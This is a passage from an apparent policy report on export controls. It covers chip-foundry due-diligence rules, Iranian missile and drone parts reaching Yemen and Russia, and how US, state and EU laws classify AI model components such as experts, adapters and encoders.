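American rules already covered the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. But a foundry sees a design and the customer's description of it, and Huawei's front companies could misdescribe the chips. In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* shifted the burden of proof by requiring foundries, and the companies that package and test chips for them, to presume that an advanced processor is an upper-tier data-centre chip. The presumption covers chips made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres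 and below, which chipmakers have used for about a decade.

The presumption removes the exemption for consumer chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips would otherwise leave out some chips not designed or marketed for data centres. A foundry making a phone processor now has to show that the processor is not an AI chip.

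The 2025 rule gave the foundry three ways to do this. It could rely on a statement from a chip designer that either had BIS approval or qualified as "authorized". It could package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or an approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count.

The transistor limit applies to the total across all the dies in a package. Four dies with 10 billion transistors each would total 40 billion, so the presumption would stand even though each die is far below the limit. A foundry can count the transistors on a die it makes, but unless it knows who will package the die, it cannot tell how many dies the customer will combine.

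In the M-11 case, the State Department had to prove what was inside the crates, and doubt led to the lighter penalty. The foundry rule instead keeps a chip in the stricter tier when there is doubt. This approach works better for chip manufacturing than it would for missile intelligence, because the foundry and its customer can produce the evidence, while an intelligence agency often cannot.

BIS let designers based in Taiwan and certain other places count as authorized for a transitional period without formal approval. In April 2026, it extended the deadline for approval applications to 31 December (BIS 2026). Applicants may keep their authorized status for 180 days after that date.

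### The rules in late 2026

The United States loosened one part of its chip policy in 2026 and tightened others. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips going to China with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip with four times the 4,800 TPP limit can therefore get a licence, though some much weaker chips still need one.

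The January policy also caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume that the seller supplies to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory has to test each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The regulations, as posted on CustomsMobile, also require applicants to add up the TPP of every chip in each item they want to export. A server with eight chips at 15,000 each would have an aggregate TPP of 120,000. Officials can then see the combined performance, even though the chip entry applies to one chip at a time.

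On 19 November BIS began applying a limit to whole data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

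Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 limit:

*12,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500*

It takes only about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

The rule adds up computing power across data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between linked sites. If two linked sites each rent 8 million TPP to Chinese customers, the total is 16 million and the chips need a licence, whereas two separate sites would each stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so would be lawful, but would make it harder for a customer to train one model across both sites.

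The usual de minimis rule does not apply, so putting an American chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it from this control. The new rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips may need a licence if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to such customers. BIS separately added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on.

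The November rule also limits how foundries can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. As a result, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Designers must now prove that their chips comply, and foundries can no longer rely on the performance their customers declare. The change threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars.

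The complaint that this is too broad is partly right, since a television chip cannot replace an AI processor. But Huawei obtained its dies because a foundry believed what front companies told it, so some independent check is needed. A physical limit, such as the 30-billion-transistor limit for a finished package, would let most consumer chips through without relying on what the designer says. Such a limit works only if a trusted company does the packaging, because a Chinese designer that receives loose dies can join as many as it likes. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

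## Missiles in Yemen and drones in Ukraine: weapons built from smuggled or uncontrolled parts

American chip controls depend on very few companies being able to make advanced processors. Much of the electronics in missiles and attack drones, however, is ordinary, and many distributors sell it. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls north-western Yemen, have fired Iranian-designed missiles that reached them in pieces despite a UN arms embargo. Supplying the main sections of these missiles was already illegal, but smugglers delivered them anyway. Russia attacks Ukraine with Iranian-designed drones that contain chips from companies all over the world, and many of the drones' parts were on no control list when their manufacturers sold them.

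### Missile wreckage in Riyadh

The UN Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in April 2015, after they seized Yemen's capital and two of the army's missile brigades sided with them. The Scud missiles in Yemen's stocks could fly about 600 kilometres at most, but in 2017 the Houthis fired four missiles at targets in Saudi Arabia more than 900 kilometres away. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018), which investigates breaches of the embargo, went to Riyadh to examine the wreckage.

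The panel concluded that Houthi engineers could not have removed enough weight from an old Scud to achieve the longer range. The wreckage matched an Iranian missile called the Qiam-1, with no tail fins, a mostly aluminium body and propellant tanks in an unusual order. A standard Qiam-1 flies only 750 to 800 kilometres, so the panel decided that the same manufacturer had designed a lighter version.

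The panel inferred from the uneven welding and build quality that the missiles had almost certainly arrived as separate sections, which Houthi engineers then had to assemble and test. It listed five sections, including the warhead, the guidance unit and the rear section with the motor.

A missile that flies 900 kilometres can very probably carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so the missile regime would almost certainly put its engine in Category I. Iran does not belong to the regime, but it was bound by the embargo. Unlike the American sanctions in the M-11 case, the embargo treated parts and whole missiles alike, so splitting a missile into sections made it easier to hide but gave the supplier no legal advantage.

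The panel tried to identify the supplier by studying markings and asking governments and manufacturers for information. Three housings from one missile carried a mark very similar to the logo of Shahid Bagheri Industries, an Iranian company. A member of the Saudi-led coalition had also seized industrial equipment near the Yemeni city of Ma'rib, including two tanks like those used to store Scud propellant. Two of the equipment's components came from Iranian factories, and foreign manufacturers had supplied three others to Iran. One of those three had a label in Farsi, and the buyer had paid for it through a European bank account.

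The maker of some American-designed air bottles in an earlier Houthi missile could not trace them because it produces so many. By January 2018 the panel had not identified the supplier or any middleman, but it still found that Iran had breached the embargo, because Iran had failed to prevent the supply and had not explained how the parts left its custody.

### Seizures at sea

Naval forces have also found missiles in pieces on their way to Yemen. In November 2019, an American destroyer found an anti-ship missile in several sections on a dhow, a small trading vessel (Gibson, 2020). On 11 January 2024, US Navy SEALs boarded another dhow near Somalia and found propulsion and guidance equipment and warheads for medium-range missiles, according to CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the region. CENTCOM (2024) announced the next month that a second boarding, on 28 January, had yielded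 more than 200 packages, some of which held ballistic missile components. Krzyzaniak (2024) sees both seizures as part of a pattern in which Iran sends parts and the Houthis assemble them.

In 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis stopped a dhow carrying a much larger cargo of more than 750 tons of weapons and parts. The American military command CENTCOM announced the seizure on 16 July in *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* (2025), and *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, dates it to June. Yemeni officials told the think tank's researchers that, according to the crew, the dhow had made the same trip twelve times in eighteen months.

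Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined the cargo, and the Jerusalem Post quotes its findings. The cargo held parts from ten types of missile, with coded labels showing which missile each part belonged to. The labels used Iranian names for the missiles instead of Houthi ones, and CAR thinks the labels were probably there to guide assembly. The cargo therefore resembled a collection of kits, whether or not any single kit was complete.

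These missile sections contained many foreign electronics. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) counted more than 800 missile and drone components with the brands of companies from at least 16 countries and territories, and could link only 5% of them to Iranian production. Its notice, *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, describes the missiles as relying on multipurpose parts. In *The supply chains and gaps in export controls* (Gornall, 2026), Wolf-Christian Paes, a member of the UN panel until 2023, says that companies exported such components to China legally, and that others then re-exported them and smuggled them into Yemen. The Yemeni case therefore also partly involved uncontrolled parts, at an earlier stage of the supply chain.

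The patrols have probably caught only a small fraction of the most important parts. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles. Some of the early ones came from the old Yemeni army, but the Houthis still depend on Iran for missile motors. The Century Foundation found that the Houthis' opponents have captured five ballistic missile motors in the whole war, all in the January 2024 shipment.

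### More production inside Yemen

The Century Foundation's researchers compiled a database of about 140 seizures. In 2020, about 35% of the seizures were of components and raw materials, mainly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025, materials for making weapons made up more than 80% of the items seized. From 2021 to 2025, 35% of all items seized came from China and 21% from Iran.

Seizures are an imperfect guide to what the Houthis import, because they also depend on where officials look. In 2025, American sanctions and Israeli air strikes pushed container ships away from Houthi ports and towards Aden, which the Yemeni government controls. Officials there intercepted dozens of shipments, including one of 44 containers. CENTCOM's *Yemeni Partners Continue to Interdict Illegal Weapons Systems and Equipment* (2025) reports that a shipment seized in Aden on 6 August held drones, jet engines and control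 components. Some of the recent rise in seized parts may be due to this change of route.

Still, other evidence suggests that the Houthis are making more of their own weapons. Satellite images show more light at night around a suspected weapons site from 2020, with the sharpest increases after 2023. According to Khabar News Agency's *Report of the UN Panel of Experts* (2026), published in Arabic, the UN panel's latest report describes growing local manufacturing and assembly with commercial electronics. The Houthis can make missile bodies, fuel and explosives, but the Century Foundation says they still need Iranian designs, motors, fins and guidance systems. Controls on the main subsystems therefore cover the right items, but nobody has managed to enforce them along the route from Iran.

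### Foreign parts in the Shahed drone

In autumn 2022, Russia began using the Shahed 136, an Iranian drone that carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) concluded from wreckage that Russia had started making its own version, the Geran-2, by July 2023. The finished drone has a reported range of up to 2,000 kilometres, which puts it in Category II of the missile regime. But very few of its components seem to meet the regime's technical thresholds for control, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025). David Hayes, an export control consultant, wrote the report with CAR for the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

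CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones, which it had documented between 2022 and 2024. It identified the brand of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those carried the brands of companies based outside Russia and Iran, in 13 countries. Across all the Iranian drones CAR examined in Ukraine, 48% of the components carried the marks of American-owned companies. A brand does not show where a chip was made, and some of the parts were counterfeits.

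Other investigators have reached similar results. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, found parts from 16 companies in the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Ukrainian intelligence documents used by reporters from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project identified hundreds of parts in the Geran-2, and only a few dozen appeared to be Russian, according to UAS Vision's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Made Almost Entirely from Western Components*. A Ukrainian military researcher said in 2026 that each drone contains about 50 components made in China and Taiwan, according to Odessa Journal's *Shahed drones now include up to 50 foreign-made components*.

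A rough figure for the share of uncontrolled parts comes from RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 study of 27 modern Russian military systems by a British defence institute. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, of which about 80 were subject to export controls, according to Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine*. That leaves about 370 kinds, or 82%, that were not:

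*(450 − 80) ÷ 450 ≈ 0.82*

RUSI counted kinds of component rather than individual pieces, and it sampled Russian systems such as cruise missiles, so the share in the Iranian-designed drones could be different. But CAR's enquiries suggest that it was high. When CAR asked manufacturers about parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, they often replied that the parts had needed no licence when they were sold.

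Many of the components RUSI found also go into household goods such as microwave ovens (Euronews, 2022). In May 2022 the US commerce secretary said Russia was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. CAR found no direct evidence of this, and buyers could still get new chips. One drone that fell in April 2023 contained a Chinese component made that January.

CAR found no sign that manufacturers had knowingly sold parts for these weapons. The parts were usually diverted after a distributor had bought them. For instance, a Japanese component in a Shahed that fell in Ukraine was the same model that UN investigators had found in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that both came from a batch it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017, supposedly for a Chinese electronics firm. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions at the time.

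### The Common High Priority List

Requiring a licence for every sale of such components would have covered a large part of the world's electronics trade. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan instead drew up the Common High Priority List, which names the kinds of goods that Russia most wants for its weapons. The UK government's *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) first appeared on 30 May 2023. In the United States, BIS published a list of 38 items that July and later added seven. By February 2024 it had added another five, for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, bringing the total to 50.

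The list uses six-digit codes from the Harmonized System, the customs classification behind the rule on unassembled goods. These codes are already in the shipping documents, so nobody has to check a product against a technical limit, and BIS says every exporter and freight company knows them. But each code covers a broad class of goods, and a chip has the same code whether it is going into a drone or a washing machine.

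| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, which Russia has great difficulty replacing |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as wireless equipment, that Russia can partly make itself |
| 3.A | Electronic components with a wider range of suppliers |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other components, such as bearings |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing circuit boards and electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their components |

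The Common High Priority List helps companies decide where to look for attempts to get around the sanctions and export controls that already restrict these goods. It does not itself create a licence requirement. The British government has translated the list into languages including Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh and Mandarin, because goods often reach Russia through other countries.

Suppose a German distributor receives an order for 20,000 processors from a new trading company in Hong Kong. As integrated circuits, the processors are in Tier 1, so the distributor should ask who will use them and whether the buyer plans to resell them. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, BIS has published advice on such questions for the nine codes that concern it most, with a sample form for the customer to certify its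 answers. Evasive answers may give the distributor grounds for suspicion, which in some countries can trigger a catch-all control.

Few companies would go to this trouble over a small order of cheap parts without some pressure. Hayes explains that the list is meant to create that pressure, because customs officers can challenge a shipment and the risk of prosecution should outweigh the profit. The United States has also put more than 200 companies in other countries on its Entity List over goods that were ending up in Russia.

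### Evidence that the list worked

The list covered more than 90% of the parts when CAR compared it with components from the Shahed drones, a Russian cruise missile and a North Korean missile. More than a quarter of the drone parts were in Tier 1. But investigators kept finding listed parts in wreckage, so the list did not cut off the supply.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand say in BIS's *Exporting Commercial Goods* that their controls and sanctions have hindered Russia's war effort. They are judging their own policy, and the claim covers all their measures together. Hayes thought in September 2025 that it was still too early to assess the list's effect.

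Trade records show that sanctions changed where Russia bought parts. KB Navis, a Russian firm that makes satellite navigation units for missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the February 2022 invasion and bought much more from a company in China. This happened over a year before the list appeared, so it shows the effect of the first sanctions and is little evidence of the list's effect.

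A Kh-69 cruise missile that fell near Kyiv in August 2024 offers some evidence of a shortage of foreign parts. Of its components, 29% of those made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. Russia may have been unable to get enough foreign parts, or may have chosen to replace them. Delivery times are a simpler explanation for some of the change. Russia built the missile between April and June 2024, and foreign parts that pass through several middlemen take longer to arrive, so the newest parts in any missile are more likely to be local. The Shahed drones, which Russia uses in far greater numbers, showed no similar move to Russian parts.

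Wreckage cannot show what Russia paid for its components or how many weapons it had to do without. Buying through several middlemen probably means higher prices and longer waits, which would hurt Russia even if every drone still contained foreign chips. Whatever the effect, Russia still produced drones on a large scale. According to one estimate in Hayes's report, a single Russian factory made at least 4,700 of them between January and August 2024.

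### Whether to control more parts

CAR argues that the components it keeps finding should be priorities for coordinated export controls, including licences. RUSI argued in 2022 that stricter rules and enforcement could make it harder for Russia to get parts. Under a licence requirement, officials would have to review a sale before the goods leave, whereas the Common High Priority List relies on sellers to notice a problem. CAR's tracing suggests that enforcement could have a wide effect, because hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors.

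Hayes doubts that longer lists would help much. Many of the simpler parts come from countries that do not apply the controls, so a new licence requirement would burden European and American sellers while Russia bought elsewhere. He also complains that British officials are asking exporters, under threat of prosecution, to prove that they checked their customers. He says that most exporters are trying to comply, and that the law gives a defence to those who had no reason for suspicion.

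Information about export restrictions can also get lost as goods pass from one company to another. Britain has restricted exports of aircraft parts to Iran since the 1980s. Because that control applies only to Iran, many British companies that do not trade there record the parts as uncontrolled. Their customers may then resell the parts without knowing about the restriction.

Hayes would prefer a broader end-use control that required a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew or had reason to suspect a forbidden use. This would spare the ordinary trade in chips. But it would not have stopped the Japanese manufacturer's sale to Hong Kong in 2017 unless the company had reason to doubt the buyer. Hayes accepts that the control could not cover parts made in countries outside the system.

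Licences would probably help most with the few components that only participating countries make well. For a common voltage regulator, they would mainly add paperwork. Inspecting large distributors looks more promising, because distributors handle many kinds of part and can see unusual orders that a manufacturer cannot.

Wider control lists would do less for Yemen, where supplying the motors and guidance systems was illegal from the start. The Century Foundation recommends a joint international effort at the main smuggling points, with steady support for local security forces. Khabar News Agency's *Washington* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States backed an extension of UN sanctions and argued that cutting off components would deprive the Houthis of their missiles. That is plausible while the Houthis cannot make motors. But Paes warns that stopping Iranian supplies might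 not be enough to end the threat, because the Houthis are expanding their own production. The more they build from commercial goods, the harder it will be to tell their supplies from Yemen's ordinary imports.

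## Export and safety rules for AI models: whether they reach parts of a model

Customs officers can stop a shipment of rocket motors or drone chips, but a part of an AI model is a file of numbers that its developer can send abroad in minutes or post online for anyone to copy. Few laws regulate AI models, and the people who wrote them were mostly thinking of whole models.

Three components help show what each text covers: an image encoder, an adapter made for an existing model, and a single expert module from a model that contains many. In each case, the developer publishes the component and keeps the rest of the model private.

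### The US control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added entry 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The rule defined parameters as any values that a model learns in training, which include its weights.

The rule explains how to count operations for a simple network. Each parameter needs about two operations when the network processes a piece of data, and four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

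*operations = 6 × N × D*

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of training data. Suppose a language model uses 500 billion parameters on each token (a short chunk of text) and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

*6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26*

This model is over the threshold. Later training counts too, but collecting and preparing the data does not.

BIS controlled the weights because the other elements of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture and code, and competitors can sometimes reverse-engineer them. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. This reasoning resembles that behind the control on fast memory, another component that Chinese companies needed and could not easily make.

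Applications to export weights faced a presumption of denial for most countries and a presumption of approval for 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could often receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips under US jurisdiction. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an online service.

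### Whether one component counts as "parameters"

Read literally, entry 4E091 covers any learned value from a covered model, even a single one, because it sets no minimum share of the weights. It does not mention components or use the phrase "specially designed".

Under that reading, the rule covers the expert module, because the threshold applies to the whole model and the expert's weights are parameters of that model. This holds even if the expert's share of the training work is far below the threshold. In the example above, a 2% share would be 2.4 × 10^24 operations. An exporter could argue that a lone expert is not "the parameters" of anything, since it cannot work by itself. The literal reading seems better, because otherwise a company could export a covered model one expert at a time.

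An image encoder's status depends on how the developer trained it. Training an encoder with 1 billion parameters separately on 10 trillion image patches takes 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of the threshold, so it would be a separate, uncontrolled model. If the developer trained the same encoder together with the large language model, its weights would be among the covered model's learned values.

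The adapter is the hardest of the three to classify. Training one on a billion tokens with the 500-billion-parameter model takes at most about 3 × 10^21 operations, which is far below the threshold if the adapter is counted alone. But the rule counts fine-tuning as part of a model's training, so the adapter could also count as the last few parameters of a model trained with slightly more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The entry gives no way to choose between these readings.

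A separate provision could subject a small component to controls because of its training data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the exporter had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add all the operations used to train the other model.

Suppose the small encoder was trained mainly on unpublished captions written by the private 1.2 × 10^26 model. Its official count of training operations would rise from 6 × 10^22 to more than 1.2 × 10^26, and exporting it privately would require a licence, although an identical encoder trained on captions written by people would not need one. BIS presumably wanted to stop companies from copying a large model's abilities into a small one, but the provision applies whether or not the small model has similar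 abilities.

### Training and stealing a model in pieces

Other parts of the rule did cover training a model in parts. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulations in an online archive of AI laws, includes the conditions for data centres that BIS had approved to receive advanced chips. Without further permission, these data centres could not train a covered model "in whole or in part" outside the partner countries. A company that trained one expert of a covered model in an approved data centre outside those countries, and the rest at home, would have broken this condition. Fine-tuning was allowed up to 25% of the operations used for the original training.

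The security conditions also covered the theft of weights in small amounts. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface. For a model that takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes, the corresponding rate is:

*1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second*

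This is the closest the rule came to dealing with staged deliveries, which caused trouble in the M-11 and Chinese car-parts cases. But it applied to data-centre security and did not help an exporter decide whether a single file needed a licence.

### Published and modified weights

None of the three components would have needed a licence once the developer published it. Entry 4E091 did not control published parameters, and the data-centre conditions exempted "intentional publication". Under US export rules, publishing generally means making something available to the public without restricting further sharing, which is similar to the missile regime's public-domain exemption. A developer that gave the expert only to selected foreign researchers could not have relied on these exemptions.

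The exemption also covered whole models, so a developer could have published every expert one by one or the complete model at once. An anti-disassembly rule would have served no purpose here, because the law did not restrict publishing the complete model.

Publishing one component would not normally have exempted the rest of the model. The exemption applied to parameters that "have been" published, and the private weights had not been. A later version of the private model was a less clear case, because the entry also exempted some models derived from "a model whose parameters have been 'published'", without stating whether all the parameters had to be public. A developer could have argued that publishing one expert was enough. BIS would probably have rejected this argument, since accepting it would have made the control very easy to avoid.

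A model derived from a published one lost the exemption when its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The entry doesn't clearly define the reference figure, which may be the number of operations used to train the published model. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 operations instead.

The difference could decide whether a model is exempt. Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, adds 2.2 × 10^25, and keeps the new weights private. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, just over the main threshold. The additional training is within the entry's limit of 2.5 × 10^25, so the new model is exempt under the entry. But if the 25% in the introduction refers to the original training, the limit there is 2 × 10^25, and the additional training exceeds it. A court would normally follow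 the entry.

### The end of the US entry and a new directive

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although people often describe the announcement as its withdrawal. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had drafted a new rule on AI chip exports but withdrew the draft in March 2026 without giving a reason.

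BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, in the same rule that set the computing limit for data centres with Chinese customers. The United States therefore had a control on model weights in its regulations for 22 months but never enforced it.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that restricted two models by name. It required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

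The directive went much further than 4E091 in one respect, since it affected people who used the models online and never received the weights. Its effect on components is less clear, because naming two models does not settle whether an adapter made for one of them, or an encoder taken out of it, would also need a licence.

### California's SB 1047: copies and combinations

State laws on advanced AI are about safety and do not license exports. California's legislature passed the most ambitious state bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have applied to "covered models", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models and take precautions against critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have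 restricted the release of dangerous covered models and their derivatives.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives much of the bill's definition of a derivative, which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the definition also included a copy combined with other software. Fine-tuning beyond the operations limit, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and made the company that did it responsible as the developer.

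Every item in the bill's definition of a derivative begins with a copy of the covered model. An adapter is not a copy, so publishing one alone would not have released a derivative. A user who attached the adapter to the model would have made a derivative, because the result is a fine-tuned copy. Likewise, a covered model connected to somebody else's image encoder would have been a derivative, but the encoder itself would not.

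An expert module taken from a covered model is harder to classify. It contains a copy of some of the model's weights, but the bill did not say whether a partial copy counts. A regulator could argue that anyone who deletes everything except one expert has copied the model and then modified the copy. The same argument would apply to an encoder that the developer trained as part of the model.

An earlier version of the bill would have helped the regulator more. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples included removing safeguards, giving the model access to tools and integrating it into other software. But it is not obvious that a fragment of a model would count as a modified model.

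In another draft, which the AI blogger Zvi reproduced in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a modified model stopped being a derivative once the modification used 25% of the computing power used for the original training. This threshold would have risen with the amount of original training, reaching 10^26 operations for a model trained with 4 × 10^26, whereas the final bill fixed the limit at 3 × 10^25.

### Distilled models in New York and California's SB 53

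New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered some small models made from large ones. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says that the act applied to models made by "knowledge distillation" from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

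The last condition would probably have excluded all three components. An image encoder that learned from a large model's captions can process pictures, but it cannot write or reason like the large model. An adapter has no useful capabilities without its base model. The expert's developer copied its weights directly, so it is not a distilled model. On this point the New York act was narrower than the federal rule, which would have counted the large model's training even if the new model could do much less.

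Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment removed both the distillation provision and the $100 million cost threshold for models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. A distilled model now counts only if it meets the general test of more than 10^26 operations. Most will not, since distillation is usually meant to produce a smaller, cheaper model.

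New York's amended RAISE Act is modeled on California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. Both laws impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their safety procedures. Neither law exempts open-weight models.

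SB 53 applies to "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. None of the three components fits this definition well. An image encoder may be adaptable to many tasks, but its output is numbers that represent a picture. Adapters and experts are parts of a foundation model rather than complete models.

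One duty in SB 53 does cover individual weights. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and the law defines a weight as a single numerical parameter in a frontier model. A company therefore could not ignore the security of an unreleased expert just because it is a fragment of a model. This duty stops applying to the expert once the company publishes it, and the law has no separate duty for publishing a fragment.

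### The EU AI Act and its "AI components"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws to use the word "components" for pieces of AI technology. It does so in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment. A company that supplies a component for such a system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical help the maker needs. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

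The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe open-source AI components broadly enough to include software, data and models. All three test components could therefore qualify. If a hospital supplier built a published encoder into a diagnostic system, the encoder's developer would not owe the supplier a written agreement unless the developer charged for the encoder. The exemption does not cover components that someone sells or otherwise makes money from, but posting a component in an open online repository does not in itself count as making money from it.

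Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of an open-source model are exempt from the first two duties if they publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. A developer that published one expert and kept the others private could not claim this exemption for the whole model.

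In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidance on which models count as general-purpose. Roughly, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An image encoder does none of these, so it would normally not qualify. An adapter is better understood as a modification of a model, which the guidance treats separately. The guidance does not cover how to classify an expert on its own, which neither generates anything useful nor modifies another model.

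A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. For an original trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24, and ordinary adapters take far less. The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at the time. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful class of models and a third of 10^23 for others.

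The same work can be classified differently under these rules. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that was trained with 10^26 operations, using another 2.8 × 10^25 operations (28% of the original amount), and keeps the new weights private. The table assumes that both models meet any cost thresholds and that the 25% in the US entry is a share of the original training operations.

| Text | Limit for modifications | Result |
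|---|---|---|
| US entry 4E091 (removed in 2026) | 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%, whichever is higher | The new weights lose the exemption for models derived from published ones |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | 25% | The new model is not a derivative |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | The new model is still a derivative |
| California's SB 53 | None; later training counts towards 10^26 | Unclear, because the text does not settle whether the company must count another developer's training |
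| EU guidance | One third | The company does not become the provider of a new model |

### Arguments over exempting open releases

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open-weight models out of its 2025 rule. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best private models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the best translation software. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers.

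BIS also exempted private models that were weaker than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal them. Each more powerful open release could therefore have extended the exemption to more private models.

The main objection is that publication cannot be undone. Khawam argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can then work only at the right "chokepoints". BIS made a similar argument about private weights, warning that a terrorist group could gain permanent use of a model from one leak, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the model's safeguards. Both dangers are at least as great when the developer posts the weights online. Under the rule, an American company would have faced a presumption of denial if it tried to send weights to one customer in India, but it could have published the same weights for everyone,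 including that customer.

The exemption made sense in January 2025 if BIS was right that no open model had reached the threshold. But it would have covered open models however capable they became, and BIS promised only to keep monitoring the risks.

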